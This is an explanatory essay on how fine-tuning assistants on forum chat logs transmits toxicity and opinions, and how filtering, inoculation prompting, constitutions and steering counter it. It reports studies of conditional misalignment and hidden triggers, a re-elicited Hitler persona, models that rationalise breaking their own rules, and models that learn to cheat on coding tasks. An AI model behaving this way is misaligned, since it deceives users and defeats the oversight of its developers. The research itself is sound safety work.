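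A system that reads a live forum can change its behavior whenever someone posts, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Many retrieval systems search a fixed collection of known sources that few people can edit. On an open platform anyone can post, so a chatbot that passes a safety test one day may behave differently the next, after an influx of trolls.

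A model that searches the web may even find posts about its own past behaviour. A week after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI explained that the newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The search results caused the problem without any retraining, and the remedy didn't require retraining either. Willison (2025), a software developer who followed the changes, records that xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

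Only people who can see the whole prompt can inspect it this way. xAI blamed an instruction about offending politically correct people for what Grok posted on X in July. The company publishes Grok's system prompts, but Willison found that this instruction was missing from the published history.

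## Can cleaning the data keep the unwanted norms out?

Removing a post's influence from a trained model is very hard, so the obvious precaution is to clean the chat logs before training. Cleaning makes models less toxic, but it works much less well against opinions and polite contempt, and removing too much can make a model worse at handling abuse.

### What each method leaves behind

The bluntest way to clean the data is to drop whole communities. But Park and colleagues found that 4–6% of comments in Reddit's most popular communities broke rules that nearly all those communities share, so dropping some communities would still leave plenty of abuse. A community's influence also spreads through the links its members post. In a public replica of GPT-2's training text, Gehman and colleagues found many news articles that came from unreliable sources or had circulated in communities that Reddit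 later banned. Dropping a community also removes its members' useful knowledge, such as what they know about gears and brakes.

A developer can instead remove single posts that score above a toxicity threshold. Suppose that of 100 replies to beginners on the bicycle forum, 30 are insults, 10 politely explain that people like them don't belong on the road, and 60 are helpful. A perfect insult filter removes the 30 and leaves the 10, whose share of the log rises from 10% to 14%. Since training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, the filtered log would teach polite contempt slightly more strongly than the original. (Screening with persona vectors might catch some of it.)

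Opinions also pass through such filters. Feng and colleagues removed potentially hateful text before training RoBERTa on partisan Reddit posts, and the resulting models still differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a 2020 paper on dialogue models, describes two ways to filter conversations. One removes a reply if a classifier flags either the reply or the conversation before it. On a forum, this would also delete calm rebukes to abusive members, which are some of the few signs of disapproval in a log. The other removes all of an author's posts if the classifier flags more than 12% of them. This would catch a rude member's contemptuous posts that are too polite to be flagged, but it would also discard any useful advice from the same person.

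With labelling, the developer keeps every post and puts a toxic or non-toxic marker in front of each one, so the model can learn a separate way of writing for each marker. The developer then adds the non-toxic marker to prompts when the model is in use. However, the abusive way of writing is still in the weights, and other prompts may bring it out.

Mixing in other text reduces the forum's share of the training data. If a tenth of the examples come from a forum where 30% of replies are insults, the forum's insults make up only 3% of the whole set. But the model learns to predict each reply from its context, so it can still learn a 30% rate for prompts that look like forum posts and a rate near zero for everything else.

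In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations, its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The experiment did not test training on a community's chat logs.

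The remaining option is to rewrite the toxic posts. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model to rewrite hateful text and trained a second on that text. As the first model wrote, the software lowered the probability of words to which the second model gave a much higher probability than the first did. It then chose the draft that best combined low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

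GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability (the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell from 54% to 18% after fine-tuning on the rewritten text. When the researchers only asked the first model to rewrite the text, the figure was 48%, so most of the reduction came from suppressing particular words.

The fine-tuned model's output was also more repetitive, and the researchers warn that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. A developer who wants a forum's voice might lose much of it. The opinions would probably remain, because the rewriting is meant to preserve meaning. Models trained by He and colleagues learned communities' opinions from text that GPT-4o had written in neutral prose.

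### Early experiments with filtering

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents. One copy trained on non-toxic documents and another on toxic ones. A third trained on documents from the same corpus, some of which carried toxicity labels, and the researchers gave it the non-toxic label when they tested it. The table shows the toxicity probability for each copy:

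| Further training | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Labelled documents | 26% | 44% | 84% |

The first two copies were trained on text from the same source, so the 54-point gap between them on non-toxic prompts is strong evidence that toxic text itself makes a model more toxic. Labelling had little effect, at least when the developer added the labels late and to only some of the documents.

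The copy of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text still produced something toxic for nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. It had already learned toxic language from GPT-2's original training data, and the further training did not erase it.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the data before any training took place. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents whose Perspective score was above a threshold:

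| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Removing the first 15% of documents produced more than half of the total reduction on non-toxic prompts. The strictest filter removed another 63% of the collection and added 11 points to the reduction.

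It also made the model worse at predicting text, roughly on par with an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. The model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Human raters found that most of the strongly filtered models' continuations with the highest toxicity scores were harmless, so some of the remaining measured toxicity was not real. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest filter, 30% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower these scores might therefore remove more harmless text about gay people without making the model less abusive.

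### Whose writing the filter removes

Filtering made the models worse at predicting all the text Welbl and colleagues tested, but the size of the effect varied by group. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering, predictions were worse for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English.

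Perspective rated the filtered model's continuations of African-American English tweets as toxic more often than its continuations of the other tweets. But human raters judged about 2% of the continuations of African-American English tweets and 4% of the others to be toxic, a gap well within the margin of error for samples of 100.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same kind of damage in GPT-2 medium. One of their four detoxification methods was further training on non-toxic comments, and the others changed how the model generated text or which output it returned. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

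One of the generation methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when a prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace this bias in detoxification methods to the labelled comments the methods rely on. Annotators who don't know a dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier trained on these comments learns to associate both the dialect and words for minority groups with toxicity. Cleaning a forum with such a classifier could therefore remove messages in some members' dialect along with the insults.

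### Pretraining on 4chan, then correcting the model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument against filtering in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly, making the toxicity easier to suppress.

A model has to represent more features, such as a topic or a tone, than its activations have dimensions. It therefore stores features as directions that partly overlap. The researchers measured how entangled a feature is by its largest overlap with any other:

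E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for all j other than i

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length one, so zero means no overlap and one means they lie along the same line. If toxicity and a harmless feature have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the harmless feature's direction. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards that of the other features as the researchers added more examples of the rare ones.

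They then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. The posts came from the same public dataset used to train GPT-4chan. Across the versions, they raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 the same. They trained each version twice with different seeds.

The researchers examined how the models represented toxicity by running 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, through the models with 0% and 25% 4chan data. For each attention head (a component that moves information between words), they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the head's activations, to tell toxic texts from harmless ones. The probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the 4chan model, but that model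 had more heads with very accurate probes.

Those heads matter because of the correction the researchers used. While the model generated text, they shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity, with weak, medium or strong steering. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and direct preference optimisation. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text:

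| Correction | ToxiGen prompts: clean | 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
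| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

After every correction, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model. On the ToxiGen prompts, weak steering of the 4chan model removed more toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage to the model's predictions. With steering, results were worse when the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%, but they were still better than the clean model's.

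The claim that correction does less damage is weaker for the other prompts. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) and loss (2.85 and 2.88). Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. The advantage on ToxiGen may also be partly due to the probes, which were trained on that dataset.

The experiment doesn't justify leaving abusive posts in a fine-tuning set. Without correction, the 4chan model was considerably more toxic than the clean one, and a developer who releases a model straight after fine-tuning it on a forum's logs skips that correction. Li and colleagues also used 4chan posts as a small part of pretraining and corrected the model afterwards, whereas fine-tuning on a forum usually comes last, when the forum's text can undo earlier corrections.

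Supervised fine-tuning, the correction most like ordinary instruction tuning, gave the 4chan model an advantage of only about two points, so a developer could not count on it to clean up a toxic model. The experiment also provides little evidence about opinions, because it measured only toxicity and how easily attackers could draw out harmful answers.

### Do the gains survive later fine-tuning?

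Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested several ways of cleaning pretraining data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), pretrained models on different versions of it, and gave all of them the same instruction and safety training. At that point, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before:

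| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus labels on harmful text, used during generation | about 8% |

The rewritten versions explained why the material was harmful. To make the moral education texts, the researchers turned the refusals into articles about ethics. They labeled harmful passages by inserting a warning marker throughout. When the finished model wrote a reply, the software repeatedly discarded the half of its candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the marker.

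Filtering alone therefore seemed to make the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point increase could be chance, though, since changing only the random seed made a bigger difference in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

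Labels worked much better when added during pretraining than later. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

The timing of the other methods also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of model and data but started adding the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth model, pretrained only on safe text, was the least safe of the four before instruction tuning. After mathematics training, the model that started at 20% was the safest with ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% worked best when the software used the labels to steer generation. Models that started earlier also saw more of the added text, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

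All these gains survived harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning is a tougher test and is closer to training on an abusive forum. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned variants of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* to misbehave. These variants did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered models did.

Their own filtering was far more durable. They removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

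O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the filter removes. Technical facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a model can't easily infer them if they are missing from its training data. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A model pretrained on polite text has still learned the words in "you are useless", and training on a few thousand forum replies could teach it to combine them. If this is right, a community's manners are among the hardest things for pretraining filters to keep out permanently.

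Image models lose some of the benefit of filtering even when they are later fine-tuned only on safe images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), this fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe output for every model. The increase was about nine percentage points for a model whose pretraining data had contained no unsafe images.

### Where to filter and where to expose

The case for exposing a model to harmful text and then correcting it is fairly strong for pretraining, because such text is a small part of the data and the developer can train the model further before anyone uses it. Rewritten or labelled text seems a better form of exposure than raw abuse, given the results of Maini and colleagues, but nobody has compared it directly with the 4chan mixture in the same model. The experiments used models with fewer than two billion parameters, far smaller than current assistants.

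Filtering pretraining data is still the better choice for keeping out dangerous technical knowledge, and for a base model that people will use without correction. Developers can also combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data and then training the model on the principles it should follow.

The case for filtering is much stronger when a developer fine-tunes an assistant on a forum's logs, because the forum's text is concentrated and often no later stage corrects what the model learns from it. In Cima and colleagues' experiment, adding ordinary political Reddit replies to the fine-tuning data made toxic replies much more common.

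At this stage, the developer can still teach the model to answer abusive people without teaching it to imitate them. Each training example can contain an abusive post followed by a reply worth copying, with the loss calculated only on the reply. Removing the abusive posts as well would give the model less practice at responding to abuse.

Cleaning the text does not correct a reward based on the community's votes. Training with such a reward made Scott and Roberts's models less truthful even when the training conversations contained no Reddit text.

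Clean text can also weaken a model's safety training, as Hawkins and colleagues found with Dolly. *DataShield* (2026) tests filtering out the 20% of ordinary instructions most likely to make a model less safe. Methods that scored examples using the model's internal activations worked best, but some models still became much less safe after filtering. Training on the unfiltered Alpaca set caused no obvious harm to Llama 3's safety but severely weakened Qwen2.5's. A developer who has cleaned a forum's logs and used them safely with one model therefore needs to test again before using them with another.

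## Can stated values override what the chat logs taught?

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on the abusive bicycle forum can also write down how it should behave, with rules such as "be patient with beginners" and "recommend helmets". AI companies call such a document a constitution or a model specification. The developer can teach the model these rules before training it on the forum's logs, attach instructions to the logs, correct the model afterwards, or put the rules in the prompt when people use the assistant.

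All four methods can change what a model does by default, but none has reliably removed a trait the model learned in training. No published study appears to have taught a model written values, then fine-tuned it on an ordinary forum's chat logs and checked which affected its behavior more. Most of the experiments below used substitutes for forum logs, such as insecure code and harmful requests.

### Documents before fine-tuning

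Developers can have a model write thousands of articles, stories and textbook passages about an AI that behaves as they want, then add these documents to the pretraining text. Predicting them teaches a model what an AI assistant tends to do, and the model may then act that way when a prompt gives it that role.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's pretraining text described AIs that acted well in high-stakes situations, such as designing their own successors. Each test question offered a good action and a tempting bad one. The model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. On questions that none of the documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out text about AI instead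 reduced the rate only from 45% to 31%.

The researchers then gave all the models the same instruction and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen the documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had not. The documents therefore still had an effect after a good deal of later training. But that training included about 150,000 safety examples, whereas an abusive forum's logs would encourage bad behaviour. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

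The subject of the later training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animal welfare. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of the ordinary Dolly instructions, it scored 35.7%. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, which is not significantly different from the original 60.2%.

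Seawell and colleagues think general advice interferes more because the model represents it and the compassion texts similarly. If so, a forum where beginners ask for advice would weaken written values faster than one where people mostly exchange code. But the experiment didn't include a copy of Llama trained without the compassion texts, so we can't tell whether 35.7% is higher or lower than it would have been without them.

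### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a harsher test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model had neither preference. They taught the constitution in three stages:

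1. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about the rules.
2. They had the original model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, kept the answers that followed it, and trained on those answers with the constitution removed.
3. They used reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding answers that followed the rules.

After training, the models almost always chose the American company and the listed cheese. The researchers then rewarded them for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests in a separate test, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, their rate was nearly as high as the original model's. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts,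 the final rate was 65%.

Even the delay may have had little to do with the rule against harm. A control model whose constitution left out that rule learned the harmful behaviour about as slowly as the others.

The constitution did change the models' reasoning. The constitution-trained models prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers. A forum-tuned assistant might similarly reason that mocking a beginner is friendly banter and so doesn't break its rule about patience.

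Some values did last. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks but still cheated less than the original model on written tasks of a different kind. Other work that Khursheed and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, the effects of constitutional documents persisted through later training on harmlessness. In another, a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of earlier value training, and a chat log full of insults would be conflicting data too.

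### Instructions attached to the logs

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts used in fine-tuning. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write a mean reply to this beginner", and leaves the replies unchanged. People then use the finished model without that request in the prompt.

The loss formula suggests why this could help. Suppose an assistant gives an insulting opening a probability of 0.05. A training reply with that opening adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, and training has to change the weights a lot to reduce it. If the added request raises the probability to 0.60, the opening adds only about 0.5, so there is less pressure on the model to become insulting in general.

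Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* and illustrate it with a simple case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed no such drop in capitals. If cruelty and slang can be separated as well as Spanish and capitals were, a developer could keep a forum's slang without its cruelty.

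The developer doesn't have to label every example. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The model learned to answer in French. For the bicycle forum, this suggests adding the request for meanness only to the 30 insulting replies and leaving the 70 helpful ones unchanged.

The inoculation experiment closest to community chat logs is in *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on 24,000 posts and replies from r/ChangeMyView. To strengthen the effect, they kept only replies that were persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.36 out of 1 from OpenAI's moderation classifier. They compared two remedies. In the first, they added a request for a mean or harassing reply during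 training. In the second, they trained the model normally and asked for a respectful reply afterwards.

Four of the five inoculation prompts produced lower harassment scores than the request for respect. The strongest wording, "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", worked better than a plain request for harassment. The prompt that failed was a request for a response that would "trigger a moderation API", which the models may not have associated with meanness. The models' replies were also rated slightly more persuasive, but the judge was another language model and may have rated polite replies higher for their politeness.

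This is encouraging for forum data, with some reservations. Unlike an ordinary log, the training set contained only toxic replies, and the researchers measured harassment but not opinions. A developer can ask for meanness in a few words, but would have to identify a forum's unwanted opinions before inoculating against them. Wichers and colleagues also report preliminary signs that the method weakens with longer training. When they used it on Reddit replies that were not toxic, the model became worse at following instructions.

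Small changes in wording can greatly weaken an inoculation prompt. In a separate experiment on flattery, training a small model with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the models refused. An assistant with strong safety training may therefore be harder to inoculate than a base model. Steering with persona vectors during training doesn't require a persuasive prompt, but it has its own drawbacks for harmless traits.

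### Eighty examples of better answers

A developer can also wait to correct a model until it misbehaves. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, were the first to show that a very small set of examples could shift a model towards written values. They worked at OpenAI and used eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

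The researchers chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote a position on each, based mainly on US law and international human rights. Their position on human appearance, for instance, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in line with the positions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and science, and the other ten focused on subjects where the model had done badly.

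After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on 40 new questions. Human raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position, from 1 to 5. The averages for the largest model were:

| Subject | Original GPT-3 | After the 80 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
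| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Toxicity scores from Perspective also fell, and most of the model's abilities changed by no more than about 1%. The largest model improved most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training set, so the model had done more than memorise its 80 training answers. Some answers were still bad. When a child described abuse by a teacher, the model recognised it and suggested telling someone, but added that the child should be grateful for having a choice.

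Solaiman and Dennison included a control model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and its toxicity fell between the other two models'. The control wasn't closely matched, because its text was ordinary prose while the value-targeted set and the test both used questions and answers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format. The experiment also started from a general base model, so it shows that 80 examples can change such a model's behavior, but not that they can undo the effects of training on thousands of forum replies.

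Dubiński and colleagues later tested correction after harmful training by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests. When a prompt asked for answers in the form of code, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model and 22.3% after training on a mix of the two kinds of data. Correcting the model afterwards seems to work much better than diluting the bad data, though it took far more than 80 examples.

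### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Preference training, which rewards a model for giving one answer over another, is a less dependable way to change opinions. In the experiment with WildChat and Alpaca, Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning had shifted the models towards the stances in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

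Later training on one standard set of preferred and rejected answers had a smaller effect, which varied by method. On abortion, immigration and climate change, the probability of a given stance moved by at most 0.13 with direct preference optimisation, 0.20 with PPO (which uses a separate reward model) and 0.27 with a method called SimPO. The SimPO shift is not trivial, given that training on WildChat had moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38 on immigration.

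Standard preference data changes a model's opinions so little because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length or tone. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive answer and one opposing answer. Training the model to prefer the supportive answers raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53 with direct preference optimisation and by 0.15 with SimPO. PPO did not change it, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

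Direct preference optimisation also worked better with the model's existing opinion than against it. When the preferred answers opposed what fine-tuning had taught, the model moved only partway. Suppose, then, that the bicycle forum has taught an assistant to dismiss helmets. Comparing rude answers with polite ones would probably leave that opinion alone. The developer would need pairs in which the better answer recommends a helmet and the worse one doesn't, and even those might only weaken the opinion. (ComPO's comparisons taught one community's preferences, so the same technique can serve either side.)

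### Rules in the prompt

Putting the rules in a system prompt is the easiest method, since it changes no weights. The prompt asks the model to play a courteous speaker but does not remove whatever made a discourteous one likely. In Cima and colleagues' experiment, the Reddit-tuned model gave 17 toxic replies even though its prompt asked for respect. On r/ChangeMyView, most of the inoculation prompts also worked better than asking for respect. Khursheed and colleagues gave their models the whole constitution again after the opposing training, but the rate of harmful answers did not come close to its earlier level.

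*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes a method between prompting and retraining. It distills documents about a constitution into small adapters and steering vectors that a developer can attach to a model and turn up or down. To isolate the values, Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted an adapter trained on control text from the one trained on the constitution. Models with the adapters were harder to talk out of their rules than models given prompts, particularly in long conversations. Turning the adapters up also made the model refuse more harmless requests. These results don't show whether the adapters could restrain a model fine-tuned on an abusive forum, where they would have to counter changes in the weights as well as hostile users.

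### Does the trait disappear?

Stated values could override a trait by removing it or only by stopping it from showing by default. Inoculation often does only the second. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous facts about Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each question about Hitler came with a request for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name with the same format request. The researchers then inoculated ten copies by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of these copies called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction back in the prompt, the nine copies in which inoculation had worked did so nearly every time. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the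 answer back at a substantial rate.

The same paper revises a result from the insecure-code experiment, in which models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching had seemed harmless. When the researchers phrased their test questions like those requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%.

Another of their prompts included, almost word for word, two of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Under this prompt, an inoculated GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was especially likely to give misaligned answers. The original model and one trained on secure code were not. A system prompt that is safe with one model can therefore bring out a hidden trait in another.

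Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training doesn't solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 0.21 without any cue and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, the idea behind the made-up word used in training. Negating the instruction often failed to stop the effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that a model's activations can help identify prompts that bring the behavior back before release, so developers wouldn't have to guess them all.

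The r/ChangeMyView result is more hopeful. Wichers and colleagues tested their models on new posts from the same forum, so the improvement held with forum-like prompts. When they asked for a mean reply, the inoculated model scored lower for harassment than the model trained without inoculation. Meanness towards a stranger's opinion may respond to prompts differently from a hidden persona, or the researchers may not have tried the prompts that would bring the meanness back. Tests for the bicycle forum should include beginners' questions in the forum's own format and system prompts that resemble the training instruction, some of which ask for the opposite.

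### Whose values should prevail?

These methods can teach almost any values. Gpt-oss-20b learned to prefer certain cheeses as readily as it learned to favour America, and Solaiman and Dennison thought their process could in theory support nearly any position. Somebody therefore has to decide when other values should override a forum's norms, and the forum's members, the developer and the wider public each have a claim to a say in that decision.

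The members' case is that they know what their words mean and have to live with a bot that talks in their space. A support group for people with a terminal illness may joke about death in ways that help its members but that a company's guidelines would forbid. Outsiders are poor judges of a community's norms. GPT-4o, for example, rejected most of the comments that subreddits valued. Solaiman and Dennison also warn that setting positions for large groups risks marginalising minority voices. But a chat log is a questionable record of what members want, because it over-represents frequent posters and leaves out people who left because of the tone. Members would have a stronger claim if they had written or voted on the specification themselves.

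The best argument for letting a developer's stated values override the logs is that the developer is responsible for the model. When Luda insulted minorities, people complained to Scatter Lab, not to the women whose private messages it was repeating. A company that must answer for a model needs the power to set its limits, and other people can read and criticise a written specification before anyone is hurt. Nobody chose the norms in a chat log as rules for an assistant. However, a developer's values also come from a particular culture. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators in a process like PALMS matter. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that they wrote from a US perspective, shaped by powerful institutions, and 74% of their raters were white.

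The wider public includes people who belong to neither group but bear the consequences. Women have a stake in what a model learns from r/Incels, and a cyclist has a stake in the forum advice an assistant repeats, even if he has never heard of the forum. Solaiman and Dennison hold that no single entity should determine appropriate behaviour for everyone, and call for work with policymakers and representatives of the affected communities. Laws and human rights offer a starting point that neither a forum nor a company can simply rewrite. But they settle few questions of tone, and a public majority can disregard a small group's customs as easily as any company can.

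I think the members' claim is strongest inside their own forum and weakens as the model reaches people who never joined. On that view, a forum could decide how sarcastic its bot should be, the developer would be responsible for how the model treats everyone else, and rules against serious harm would apply in both places.

This also changes what counts as a technical failure. A trait that returns only under forum-like prompts is a hazard in a general assistant, because any user might trigger it. The same behaviour would suit a support group that wants a bot to use the group's dark humour in its own chats and stay gentle elsewhere.
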